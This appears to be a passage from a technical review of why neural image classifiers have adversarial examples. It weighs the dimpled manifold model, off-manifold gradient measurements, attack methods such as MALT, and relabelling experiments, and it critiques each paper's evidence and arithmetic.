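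According to the model, training first brings the boundary close to the data in a fast "clinging" phase, then bends it around the examples in a slower "dimpling" phase. In this account, networks also develop steep gradients perpendicular to the data because such gradients make training easier.

Training should pull the decision boundary towards the data, because misclassified examples affect it much more than correctly classified ones. Suppose the boundary starts well above a region that contains both classes. Every example in the region gets the same label, so half are misclassified, and training moves the boundary down towards them. The other half are already on the correct side and have little effect. If the boundary starts below the region, the same process moves it up.

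A small formula makes the argument for steep gradients clearer. Let z be the height above the sheet and suppose that near it the output is

f(x, z) = h(x) + gz.

The boundary is at z = −h(x)/g. If the outputs on the data are ±1, the dimples are 1/g deep, so a slope of g = 10 gives dimples 0.1 deep. A steeper slope makes the boundary flatter, and Shamir and colleagues expect networks to learn flatter boundaries more easily.

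But the formula does not show that a steep g helps gradient descent. On the data, z is zero, so the output is h(x) whatever g is. Although a larger g flattens the boundary, h must still rise from −1 to +1 over the same distance between neighbouring clusters. Whether a steep g helps depends on the network and the optimiser, and the paper gives only an intuitive argument on this point.

### What the measurements show

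The low-dimensional tests used a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The decision boundary moved close to the data within a few epochs and then developed dimples. Both data sets are flat, so these tests do not show how a boundary behaves around a curved manifold.

Their steep slopes may also come from the starting weights. The network had 4000 hidden neurons with fixed output weights of +1 or −1, about 63 times larger in magnitude than the 1/√m used in Melamed and colleagues' theorems. With PyTorch's default first-layer weights and half the neurons active, the vertical slope in the three-dimensional test is typically about 15 before training. At that slope, in a cube of side 1, a vertical move of 0.2 cancels an output of 3.

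On CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues tracked the average distance from test images to the decision boundary of a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier. The distance dropped quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further. This is consistent with two phases of training, although they note that the distance was already small at the start. A shrinking distance also doesn't show that the boundary follows the shape of the data.

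They needed the manifold for the claim about perpendicular gradients, so they approximated it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to k numbers and reconstructs it. They computed the k directions in which the reconstruction can change, then divided the length of each adversarial perturbation by the length of its on-manifold part. They also ran attacks restricted to on-manifold or off-manifold directions.

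| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold dimension / ambient dimension | 16 / 784 | 128 / 3072 | 3584 / 150,528 |
| Length ratio, random vector | 7 | 4.89 | 6.48 |
| Length ratio, adversarial perturbation | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| On-manifold distance, relative to unrestricted | 3.64 | 6.23 | 5.70 |
| Off-manifold distance, relative to unrestricted | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

Off-manifold attacks needed almost no extra distance, while on-manifold attacks had to move the input four to six times as far. The on-manifold perturbations also made meaningful-looking changes to MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, such as adding a loop to a 7 to make it a 9.

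However, the rows of the table largely repeat one measurement. If the network is roughly linear near an image, the on-manifold distance is R times the unrestricted distance, where R is the length ratio. The off-manifold distance is 1/√(1 − 1/R²) times the unrestricted distance, which gives factors of 1.04, 1.02 and 1.02 for the three data sets. The measured distances match both predictions well. The on-manifold part produced only 8%, 4% and 2% of the change in output, which is also close to the linear prediction of 1/R², or 7%, 3% and 3%.

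R is below the value for a random vector on MNIST and ImageNet, so the perturbations there leaned towards the manifold more than chance would predict. On CIFAR-10 they leaned slightly away from it. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST is an exception because a linear classifier can handle it. They do not explain ImageNet in the same way, but stress that the on-manifold effect was tiny on all three data sets.

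A network can be vulnerable to off-manifold perturbations even if its gradient does not especially favor those directions. When 98% of directions are off-manifold, a random gradient is mostly off-manifold too. The numbers do not support the stronger claim that training produces unusually steep gradients perpendicular to the manifold.

The autoencoder is another weak point. The average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 2.1 on MNIST, 7.9 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet, while the unrestricted adversarial distances implied by the table's factors are about 1.0, 0.3 and 0.15. The directions are therefore estimated at points much farther from the image than its adversarial example is. The autoencoder also discards low-variance directions in which real images vary, and some of these carry information about the label.

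Later papers mostly cite the model without testing it. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) lists it among several rival explanations and calls the cause of adversarial examples an open problem. Haldar and colleagues cite it as consistent with their own theory. A proof by Melamed and colleagues, published two years after the model and with an author in common, challenges it most directly. In their flat setting, the steep off-data slope comes from random initial weights that training cannot change, so the network does not "develop" the slope, and the slope does not help it fit the data.

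Shamir and colleagues respond to one competing explanation, which attributes adversarial examples to features that predict the label but are easy to disturb. They consider the two explanations complementary, and they interpret geometrically an experiment that trains a network on mislabelled adversarial images.

### What smooth functions permit

Correct outputs on the data place almost no restriction on the normal gradients. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove this for curved manifolds. Given a smooth function on the manifold, there is a smooth function on the whole space that agrees with it on every data point and has normal derivatives of one's choice. (The chosen derivatives must satisfy a technical condition.)

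The circle of radius 1 shows how this works. Let h(θ) be the desired output at angle θ, and let r be the distance from the origin. Near the circle, define

F(r, θ) = h(θ) + g(θ)(r − 1).

On the circle the last term is zero, so g doesn't affect any training or test output, but the slope in the normal direction is g(θ). If h = 1 and g = 100, the boundary is at r = 0.99. This is the curved counterpart of tilting a linear boundary along an off-data direction, but it doesn't require an off-data direction.

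Anders and colleagues studied explanation methods, which use gradients to show which inputs drove a decision. In their example, a bank scores loan applicants with weights of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank adds a third input, tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Because 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every applicant, adding 1000 times it to the score changes no decision. The weights become 0.9, 400.1 and −1000, and gender seems not to matter. The new model is also fragile, since an error of 0.001 in the tax figure shifts the score by 1.

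For neural networks they had no closed formula, so they trained a second network to match the first one's outputs while its own gradients matched a chosen target. The outputs also matched approximately on test data. Ordinary networks can therefore represent such functions, at least approximately. But the researchers had to add the target to the loss, and the theorem does not imply that training on labels alone would produce anything similar.

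Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, draws a related distinction between whether an escape from the correct label exists near the data and whether a given attack can carry it out. The theory assigns each data point an "escape energy", the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary along the permitted paths, and measures the share of the data with an energy below a given threshold. If only straight moves in the normal space are permitted, Open Problem 7.1 is the question of when this energy is small. The framework takes the classifier as given, so it provides a definition for the problem but does not solve it.

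### What training produces

Evidence suggests that the normal gradients of trained networks are far from arbitrary. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) studies the internal activations of language models, which also seem to lie near low-dimensional manifolds. It examines a tool that reads out which words an activation makes more likely by averaging the derivatives of the model's last layer with respect to an earlier one.

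They prove a result much like that of Anders and colleagues. Under mild conditions, changing the model away from the manifold can change this average arbitrarily without changing any of the model's outputs on the manifold. They also train a small modification to a real model that replaces one word in the readout with an unrelated one but barely changes the model's outputs.

In unmodified models, however, much of the readout's accuracy depended on the normal part of the derivatives, and keeping only the tangent part made the readout considerably worse. Mackey and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity, regularisation and the optimiser, all of which restrict how a trained model extends beyond its data. They studied activations rather than inputs, relied on estimated tangent spaces, and did not measure robustness, but their results count against treating normal gradients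 in trained networks as leftover noise.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports a consistent result in image space. It uses a trained network's weights to compute a small subspace of input directions around a given input. Adversarial perturbations fooled the network 28.01% of the time. Removing their component in that subspace lowered the rate to 9.20%, while removing their component in a random subspace of the same size lowered it only to 25.42%. The effective directions are therefore few and depend on the trained network, but the comparison does not show whether they are normal to the data.

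If the data manifold spans the input space, no weights stay frozen during training, so the normal gradients can't be calculated from them. The same weights fit the labels and determine those gradients, so a theory would have to track both the fit and the gradients throughout training.

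## Do adversarial examples of deep networks leave the data?

No theory gives the off-manifold gradients of a deep network trained on curved data, so researchers have had to measure where adversarial examples lie. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) reported the first detailed measurements on nonlinear models.

### Images with a known manifold

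Nobody knows the exact manifold of real images, so Stutz and colleagues built a data set, FONTS, with a known manifold. It contains 28 × 28 images of the letters A to J in 1000 typefaces, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random. Six numbers describe the transformation, so the images of one letter in one typeface form a six-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space. The program that draws the images is differentiable, so gradient descent can find the point on this surface closest to any given image.

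They also used FashionMNIST, handwritten digits from EMNIST (a larger collection in the MNIST format), and face photographs from CelebA, which the network had to label male or female. For all three datasets, they approximated each class's manifold with a VAE-GAN, a generative model whose encoder compresses an image to a short code and whose decoder turns the code back into an image.

Stutz and colleagues used Adam to train small convolutional classifiers with batch normalisation. They trained five networks for each training set size, which ranged from 250 to 40,000 images. The main attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

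### Adversarial examples on the manifold

An on-manifold attack changes the numbers used to generate an image instead of changing the pixels directly. On FONTS, these numbers are parameters such as rotation and shear, and on the other data sets they are the VAE-GAN's latent code. Stutz and colleagues count the result as an adversarial example only if the original label is still the most probable one. Turning a 5 into a 6 therefore does not count, and they used a separate generator for each class to prevent it.

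On-manifold adversarial examples existed on all four data sets but were much harder to find than ordinary ones. The changes looked meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. They also altered the pixels more than ordinary attacks did. On CelebA, most of the examples looked unrealistic because the generator reproduced faces poorly.

Networks trained on more images made fewer test errors and resisted on-manifold attacks better. The two improvements tracked each other closely on FONTS and EMNIST, and less closely on FashionMNIST. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary test errors that an attacker finds by searching. If so, training on them should improve test accuracy. It clearly did on FONTS, especially with few training images, and helped less on EMNIST. On FashionMNIST it helped only when the attack used simple rotations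 and shifts instead of the imperfect generator.

By contrast, the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed with the number of training images, except on adversarially trained networks. A ceiling effect could explain part of this, since changing each pixel by up to 0.3 is enough to fool most ordinary networks on simple images. But on CelebA, the average perturbation size, which has no such ceiling, led to the same conclusion.

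Frozen weights would produce this pattern, because training on more examples does not change the weights in directions orthogonal to those examples. Any other weakness that more data of the same kind does not correct would also produce it.

The result is also relevant to a dispute about whether accuracy and robustness conflict. Stutz and colleagues object that a well-known theoretical argument for a conflict lets the attacker change the true label, and that an experimental comparison mixed different architectures. In their tests, more data improved accuracy without reducing robustness. On FONTS, adversarial training needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data as ordinary training to reach the same accuracy.

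### How far ordinary attacks leave the manifold

To test whether ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, Stutz and colleagues projected each one onto it and measured the distance. On FONTS they searched for the closest image the generator could produce with the same letter and typeface. On EMNIST they found the 50 nearest neighbours of the adversarial example, took the differences between these neighbours and the original image, and projected the perturbation onto the subspace spanned by those differences.

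They did this for 4377 adversarial examples on FONTS and 3837 on EMNIST. On FONTS the projection almost always led back to the original image, and on both data sets the distance to the manifold was about equal to the length of the whole perturbation. They conclude that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold in an almost orthogonal direction.

They also give a theoretical reason. A well-trained network has a loss close to zero everywhere on the manifold. If the loss is constant along the manifold, its gradient is orthogonal to the manifold, so an attack that follows the gradient must leave it.

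The argument is correct if the loss is exactly constant along the manifold, but not if it is only almost constant, because a low loss makes the gradient short without determining its direction. Suppose that the output is 10 at some image and falls by 1 per unit of distance, both along the manifold and in one normal direction. The logistic loss is then about 0.00005 at the image and still only 0.0003 after a move of 2 along the manifold. Yet the gradient is at 45° to the manifold, because the loss changes at the same rate in both directions.

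### What a random direction would do

Near-orthogonality is also what chance predicts, as it was for the perturbations measured for the dimpled manifold model. A random direction in d dimensions has on average a share k/d of its squared length in any given k-dimensional subspace. The part outside has a length of about

√(1 − k/d)

times the whole. For the 50-dimensional subspaces on EMNIST this is √(1 − 50/784), or about 97%, and for the six-dimensional surfaces of FONTS it is 99.6%. A random perturbation of length 4 would therefore end up 3.87 from the EMNIST subspace. Stutz and colleagues compared ordinary adversarial examples with on-manifold ones and with test images, but not with random noise of the same length.

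Showing that a network is especially sensitive off the manifold requires a comparison per direction. Let S be the share of the gradient's squared length in the tangent space. The average squared slope is then proportional to S/k in a tangent direction and to (1 − S)/(d − k) in a normal one. Their ratio is

[(1 − S)/(d − k)] / [S/k],

which equals 1 when S = k/d. For k = 50 and d = 784, three quite different networks would all seem to have nearly orthogonal gradients:

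| Share S in the tangent space | Length outside it | Normal sensitivity relative to tangent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.5% | 6.7 |
| 6.4% (chance) | 97% | 1 |
| 20% | 89% | 0.27 |

In the last row, the network's sensitivity, measured by squared slope, is just over a quarter as large in a typical normal direction as in a typical tangent one. An attacker would still move mostly off the manifold, because they can combine 734 normal directions.

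The L∞ limit adds to the problem because it favors changing every pixel by the same amount, so the attack follows the signs of the gradient more than the gradient itself. Even if a gradient lay entirely within a random 50-dimensional subspace, the part of its sign vector outside that subspace would be nearly 60% as long as the whole sign vector.

*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) tracks the fraction of the gradient that lies in the tangent space during training and compares it with the fraction expected for a random vector, including for a network trained on random labels. It also splits feature attributions (maps of how much each pixel contributed to a decision) into tangent and normal parts. Only the tangent part had visible structure. Either weights left over from random initialization or a learned response to fine detail would make the normal part look unstructured.

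### How many directions matter

A different test with a random control starts from the network and asks which input directions it amplifies. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* derives such directions from the ReLU layers. For a given input, a ReLU layer has the same effect on its vector of incoming values z as a matrix:

σ(z) = (I − vvᵀ)z,

where v is a unit vector along the negative entries of z. Each layer contributes one such v, and multiplying it by the transposed weights of all earlier layers gives a direction in the input space. The MNIST network in the experiments had three ReLU layers, and rewriting its two pooling layers in terms of ReLUs added four more. The result is a subspace of only seven dimensions out of 784, which changes from image to image.

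Removing the component in this subspace makes about two thirds of successful perturbations fail, compared with about 9% for a random subspace of the same dimension. The two-thirds figure does not measure how much of each perturbation lies in the subspace, because removing even a modest component restores the correct answer when a perturbation barely crosses the decision boundary. The 9% that failed in the control must have been of this kind, since seven random dimensions contain on average 0.9% of a vector's squared length.

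Attacks along one of the seven directions at a time were also fairly weak. These attacks could be as long as 30% of the image's norm, but they fooled the network on 7.79% of images, compared with 1.88% for random vectors. The full attack fooled it on 28.01% of images with a limit of 10%.

A training experiment provides further evidence that the directions matter. The researchers added a penalty on the output changes associated with the seven directions, which raised accuracy under attack from 17.54% to 60.33% for perturbations of up to 15% of the image's norm. Standard adversarial training with 40 attack steps per update reached 76.03%. For perturbations of up to 2%, the two methods performed about equally well.

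If the first layer is fully connected, each of the seven directions is a weighted sum of that layer's weight vectors, like the universal off-data perturbation of Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, so it contains the vectors' frozen parts. The network here was convolutional, so its weight vectors may have had no frozen parts.

Broader measures of sensitivity give larger numbers. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) splits a model's gradients into contributions from individual training examples and counts the main directions among them. It finds about 94 around MNIST test images (12% of the input dimensions) and about 1064 around CIFAR images (34%). The remaining directions have small but nonzero effects. Many MNIST pixels are always black, so the model responds slightly to changes that never occur in the data.

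### Adversarial training and the removal of tilt

Comparing two networks on the same images also avoids the problem with chance, because both have the same random baseline. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. They passed each adversarial example through a VAE-GAN's encoder and decoder and measured how far the reconstruction was from the input. They used only L2 attacks for this, because an L∞ limit changes the direction of the gradient.

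On all three data sets, adversarial examples of adversarially trained networks were closer to the manifold. Training against stronger attacks brought them closer still. The share of a perturbation that leaves the manifold therefore depends on training as well as the number of available directions. However, Kim and colleagues discarded attacks that failed to change the label. A robust network resists more attacks, so its remaining examples may come from unusual images.

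Kim and colleagues explain the result with Tanay and Griffin's tilting hypothesis. They conjecture that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt along low-variance directions, so that the shortest path across it leads towards the other class. They tested this with two-layer ReLU networks on two Gaussian clusters in the plane. Ordinary training produced a tilted boundary. Adversarial training reduced the tilt, and training with a stronger attack reduced it further.

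The linear theory predicts this, since adversarial training shrinks the weights along low-variance directions. But the image experiments measured only distances to an approximate manifold, so they do not show whether the directions that lost influence had low variance, zero variance or neither.

Gradients that stay near the manifold also look more meaningful to people. An adversarially trained network's gradient often traces the outline of the object, while an ordinary network's gradient looks like noise. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) attributes this to off-manifold robustness, meaning the model is more robust to changes off the manifold than along it.

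The gradient g has a tangent part g_T and a normal part g_N. If we add random noise with standard deviation s in every direction, then to first order the tangent noise changes the output by about s‖g_T‖ and the normal noise by about s‖g_N‖. If the model is much more robust to the normal noise than to the tangent noise, g_N must be much shorter than g_T, so the gradient lies close to the tangent space.

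This condition is far stricter than beating chance. Srinivas and colleagues estimated 128-dimensional tangent spaces for CIFAR-10, which leaves 2944 normal directions. For g_N to be merely as short as g_T, the average squared slope must be 23 times smaller in normal directions than in tangent directions.

Srinivas and colleagues prove that Bayes-optimal classifiers, which predict as well as the true label probabilities allow, are robust to perturbations off the data manifold. They observe the same property in networks trained with a penalty on gradient length, with input noise or with adversarial examples. These methods can also make a network too robust. Srinivas and colleagues distinguish three regimes of weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness, and find that a network's regime affects both its accuracy and how its gradients look.

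Kim and colleagues had already found on CIFAR-10 that stronger adversarial training mostly improved the scores of a network's gradients but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images. They scored gradients by replacing the pixels that had the largest gradient values, retraining the network and recording how much accuracy fell.

### How linear networks are near an image

Many networks with random weights are nearly linear between an input and the decision boundary, so the linear distance formula also applies to them. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) proved that a class of trained two-layer networks is also nearly linear in off-data directions. They used the setting of the 2023 theorem by Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, but replaced the ReLU with a smooth activation whose slope is always at least some positive constant. One example is a smoothed version of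 the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small number instead of setting them to zero.

Let ℓ again be the number of off-data directions, m the number of hidden neurons and L a bound on how fast the activation's slope changes. With probability at least 1 − p over the random start, an off-data move of length at most R changes the off-data gradient by at most

20LR [√(log(m/p)/ℓ) + log(1/p)/m].

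If a constant share of directions is off-data, the gradient has at least a constant length. The relative change therefore tends to zero as the dimension grows, provided m grows at least in proportion to ℓ and R grows more slowly than √ℓ.

Together these bounds imply that an off-data adversarial example exists at about the distance the linear formula gives. They also cover wide networks, which the 2023 existence theorem excludes. The smooth activation makes this possible, because a neuron can no longer switch off and stop contributing to the slope.

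Like the earlier theorem, the bound is informative only in very high dimensions. With 784 inputs, 752 off-data directions, 1000 neurons, L = 1 and p = 0.01, the bound exceeds the length of the whole gradient after a move of about 0.4, but cancelling an output of 3 would take a move of at least 3.

MALT is an attack that applies the linear formula to networks with many classes. The strongest standard attack at the time, AutoAttack, targeted the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. MALT instead targets the nine with the smallest estimated distance. It estimates the distance to each wrong class by dividing the gap between that class's score and the correct class's score by the length of the difference between the two classes' gradients. On one ImageNet photograph, MALT succeeded by targeting a class whose score ranked 52nd.

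The researchers compared the attacks on nine adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. MALT fooled every network on at least as many images as AutoAttack did, but the gain was at most 0.07 percentage points. MALT was also about five times faster on ImageNet. The successful target was more often at the top of MALT's ranking than at the top of the ranking by score, which is better evidence for near-linearity than the small gains in success.

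They also measured the gradient's relative change directly, on one network for each data set. It was very small for random steps and larger for adversarial ones. The average for adversarial steps was nearly the same on both data sets, although ImageNet inputs have 49 times as many dimensions. This result doesn't establish near-linearity in the formal sense, which requires the change to shrink towards zero as the dimension grows.

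### Fifty directions to the boundary

Networks without adversarial training are less linear. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the network's label, then for the shortest one orthogonal to the first, and so on until they had 50. The table shows how a ResNet-50's accuracy fell when images were perturbed along only the first or only the tenth of these directions. The figures are relative to the network's accuracy on unperturbed images, which was 95% after ordinary training and 91% after adversarial training.

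| L2 length | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 84% | 86% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 10% | 80% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65% | 87% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 74% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 17% |

For the ordinary network, a perturbation of length 0.5 was enough to reach the decision boundary in each of the first ten directions, for every image. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly up to the fiftieth direction. It was usually not much greater in random directions between these axes, so the boundary is close throughout a large subspace and not only in isolated directions.

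A linear classifier could not behave like this. With two classes, only movement along w changes the output, so an exact search would find only one direction. With ten classes, it would find at most nine, because the differences between ten weight vectors span at most nine dimensions. An inexact search could find several orthogonal directions that each partly align with one effective direction, but they would require larger perturbations. Finding ten or more directions therefore suggests that the gradient changes direction as the input changes.

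Curvature measurements support this. The ordinary network's boundary curved much more within the adversarial subspaces than within random ones. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther away and flattened it. MALT's measurements came from adversarially trained networks, so they may overstate how linear ordinary networks are.

Paiton and colleagues did not compare their directions with a data manifold, but counting dimensions gives a lower bound on the off-manifold share. Their 50 orthogonal directions, each of length 1, have a total squared length of 50. If CIFAR-10 has about 30 intrinsic dimensions, at most 30 of that total can lie in the tangent space, so at least 40% is off-manifold. For random directions the share would be 99%, so this bound does not show that adversarial directions leave the data more than random ones do.

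### The region a network assigns to a class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the whole set of inputs that a network assigns to a class with at least 90% confidence. They sampled it by starting from images of random noise and following the gradient until the network's confidence passed the threshold. They then computed the participation ratio of the samples,

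(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²,

where the λⱼ are the variances along the principal components. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and equals the ambient dimension if the variance is the same in every direction.

| Images | Participation ratio | Ambient dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images of one CIFAR-10 class | about 10 | 3072 |
| Region of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network | about 3060 | 3072 |
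| Region of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | about 250 | 3072 |
| Natural images of one ImageNet class | about 20 | 150,528 |
| Region of an ordinary ImageNet network | over 130,000 | 150,528 |

CLIP, a model that matches images to text, gave a similar result. Its regions for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of meaningless letters both had ratios above 135,000.

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with a lower ratio tended to be more accurate under attack. Salvatore and colleagues propose that high dimension causes adversarial examples, because a region that extends in nearly every direction is close to every image. In their simplified model, the expected squared distance from a random point to a d-dimensional ellipsoid in D dimensions includes a term (D − d)/6, which shrinks as d grows. In the real networks, too, random noise was farthest from the region when the ratio was lowest.

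The two measurements are not independent, however. For any continuous classifier, however robust, the set of inputs above a confidence threshold has the full ambient dimension if it contains any point inside the permitted pixel range. The participation ratio describes how the samples spread, and each sample starts as noise with equal variance in all directions. If the region is close to this noise, the samples barely move and their ratio stays near 3072. A high ratio may therefore result from a short distance to the region rather than cause it.

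The correlation with robustness is still informative, because Salvatore and colleagues found that distances from natural images closely followed those from noise. In the most robust networks, samples from the classes with the lowest ratios began to look like the right animal. One network's deer region had a ratio of 80, and people could recognise deer in its samples.

Salvatore and colleagues also checked whether the regions line up with the data. They measured the angles between the principal components that hold 90% of the variance of natural images and the same number of leading components of the region. For ordinary networks, the alignment was no better than chance, as expected if the samples are still mostly noise. For the most robust networks, whose samples have to move much farther, it was only slightly better.

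## Evidence for causes other than off-data directions

A network can have adversarial examples even if its training data vary in every input direction. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, showed this with the task of telling which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. The spheres have radii of 1 and 1.3 and span all 500 dimensions of the input space, so there are no off-data directions.

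### Errors on the spheres

Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 20 million test points. They then ran a gradient attack that returned each point to its sphere after every step, so the correct label never changed. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

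They also proved a bound on this distance. If a model has accuracy p on the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The proof uses the fact that, among all error regions of a given area, a spherical cap is on average farthest from the other points. A single coordinate of a random point on the sphere is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√n. A cap that covers a share 1 − p of the sphere therefore starts at a height of Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. Most points have a height close to zero, so this is roughly their distance from the cap.

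In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to 0.10. Doubling that limit requires reducing the error rate to about two in a million. Gilmer and colleagues measured distances close to the bound across 60 networks of three designs.

A simpler network shows how such rare errors arise. It squares its hidden values, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1, where the zᵢ are rotated input coordinates. It is correct everywhere only if all 500 coefficients αᵢ lie between 0.59 and 1. After the network was trained on a million examples, more than half of its coefficients were outside this range, yet it made no errors on 20 million test points. The effects of the wrong coefficients average out on a typical point, but an attacker can cause an error by moving the point towards an axis with a wrong coefficient.

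Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that the spheres were undersampled. Even 50 million examples are very few, because less than 10⁻³² of the inner sphere lies within distance 1 of any one example. The simpler network got all 500 coefficients right when it had unlimited fresh examples, which also supports the objection. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell sampled their own manifolds carefully and found that adversarial examples exist even when a network classifies the whole manifold correctly.

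The two results are compatible because one concerns errors on the manifold and the other concerns errors near it. Gilmer and colleagues' attack found no errors on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions, and most estimates of the intrinsic dimension of MNIST and CIFAR-10 are well below 100. Stutz and colleagues did find on-manifold errors in image classifiers, but these required larger changes than ordinary adversarial examples.

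The geometry of MNIST does not force errors to be close to the digits. Gilmer and colleagues cut across a high-variance principal component to construct a region that contains 1% of the digits but is on average 6.59 away from a digit. An ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. A cut across a low-variance component gave a region that contains only 0.01% of the digits, at an average distance of 0.084. Boundary tilting along a low-variance direction has the same effect.

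### Training on adversarial images with the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that adversarial perturbations often change real evidence about the label. They define a feature as any number computed from the input. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and a useful feature is non-robust if a small perturbation can destroy or reverse that correlation.

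A low-variance direction can be a useful feature that a small perturbation makes useless. If the direction has standard deviation 0.01 and correlation 0.1 with the label, shifting every input by 0.001 along it, against the input's label, cancels the correlation. An off-data direction cannot be a useful feature, because every example has the same value along it.

Their main experiment had four steps:

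1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Choose a new class for each training image, and add a small perturbation that makes the network predict that class.
3. Label the altered image with the new class.
4. Train a fresh network on the altered images only, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

| Training labels | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
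| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| New class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New class determined by the old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new labels look wrong to a person. When the new classes are random, the visible object gives no information about the label. When they follow the fixed rule, the object is misleading. For example, if every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns from the visible dogs will classify clean dogs as cats. The useful link between images and labels must therefore come from the perturbations, which must contain patterns that also occur in clean images of the new class.

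Purely off-data perturbations could not produce this result in a linear model. Clean test images have no component in P⊥, so what the second model learned about those directions would not affect its outputs on these images. Its accuracy would be at chance with random labels and below chance with the fixed rule.

Ilyas and colleagues use the result to argue against Tanay and Griffin's suggestion that overfitting causes adversarial examples, since a quirk of the training sample would not help on test images. The result does not rule out boundary tilting, because the boundary can tilt along a low-variance direction that contains real evidence about the class. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, and cite Preetum Nakkiran's construction of adversarial examples from which a network cannot learn a good classifier.

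In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set meant to contain only robust features, and reported that ordinary training on it gave a fairly robust network. When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, they got only 2.0% accuracy under attack at 8/255 per pixel, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the data set still contained non-robust features.

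### A geometric explanation of the same result

Shamir and colleagues explain the relabelling experiment without appealing to robust and non-robust features. In their two-class version, the first network's boundary passes a distance ε below each cat image and ε above each image of guacamole. The attack moves cats down and guacamole up by 2ε, which warps the sheet of training images. The second network's boundary first follows the warped sheet, then moves back by ε to fit the new labels. It ends up close to the first boundary, so clean cats are again on the cat side.

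In the formula f(x, z) = h(x) + gz, z is the height above the original sheet, and a positive output means "cat". A clean cat image is at z = 0, so its output is h(x), which must be positive for this explanation to work. But the second network is trained on that cat only at z = −2ε, with the label "guacamole", which pushes h(x) down. If h starts at zero, it becomes negative and the network misclassifies the clean cat.

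The explanation therefore works only if the boundary follows the warped sheet before it fits the labels. A deep network might train that way, but Shamir and colleagues support this step with a schematic drawing rather than a measurement.

### Proofs for one hidden layer

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that learning from perturbations can work. They studied a network with one hidden layer of leaky ReLU units, trained by gradient flow without a time limit on N nearly orthogonal examples. Under these conditions the decision boundary is linear, and the predicted class is the sign of

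F(u) = Σ λₙ yₙ (xₙ·u),

where u is the input and all the λₙ are positive. The best perturbation of length ε is a multiple of Σ λₙyₙxₙ. This is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it lies entirely in the data subspace P.

The second network trains on the perturbed images with new labels yₙ′. Its prediction is the sign of

Σ λₙ′ yₙ′ (xₙ·u) / Σ λₙ′ + ε F(u) / ‖Σ λₙ yₙ xₙ‖.

The first term comes from the mislabelled images and the second from the perturbations. The second term is a positive multiple of F(u), so its sign always matches the original classifier's answer. If the new labels are random, the contributions to the first term mostly cancel. For a test input that correlates weakly with all the training examples, the first term shrinks as 1/N and the second only as 1/√N. With enough examples, the two networks agree except on inputs that closely resemble a few training images.

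In experiments with random new labels and L2 perturbations, test accuracy was 92.9% on MNIST and 77.1% on CIFAR-10. Kumano and colleagues also added the perturbations to images of pure noise. Networks trained only on these images reached 27.9% accuracy on MNIST and 30.2% on FashionMNIST, but stayed at chance on CIFAR-10.

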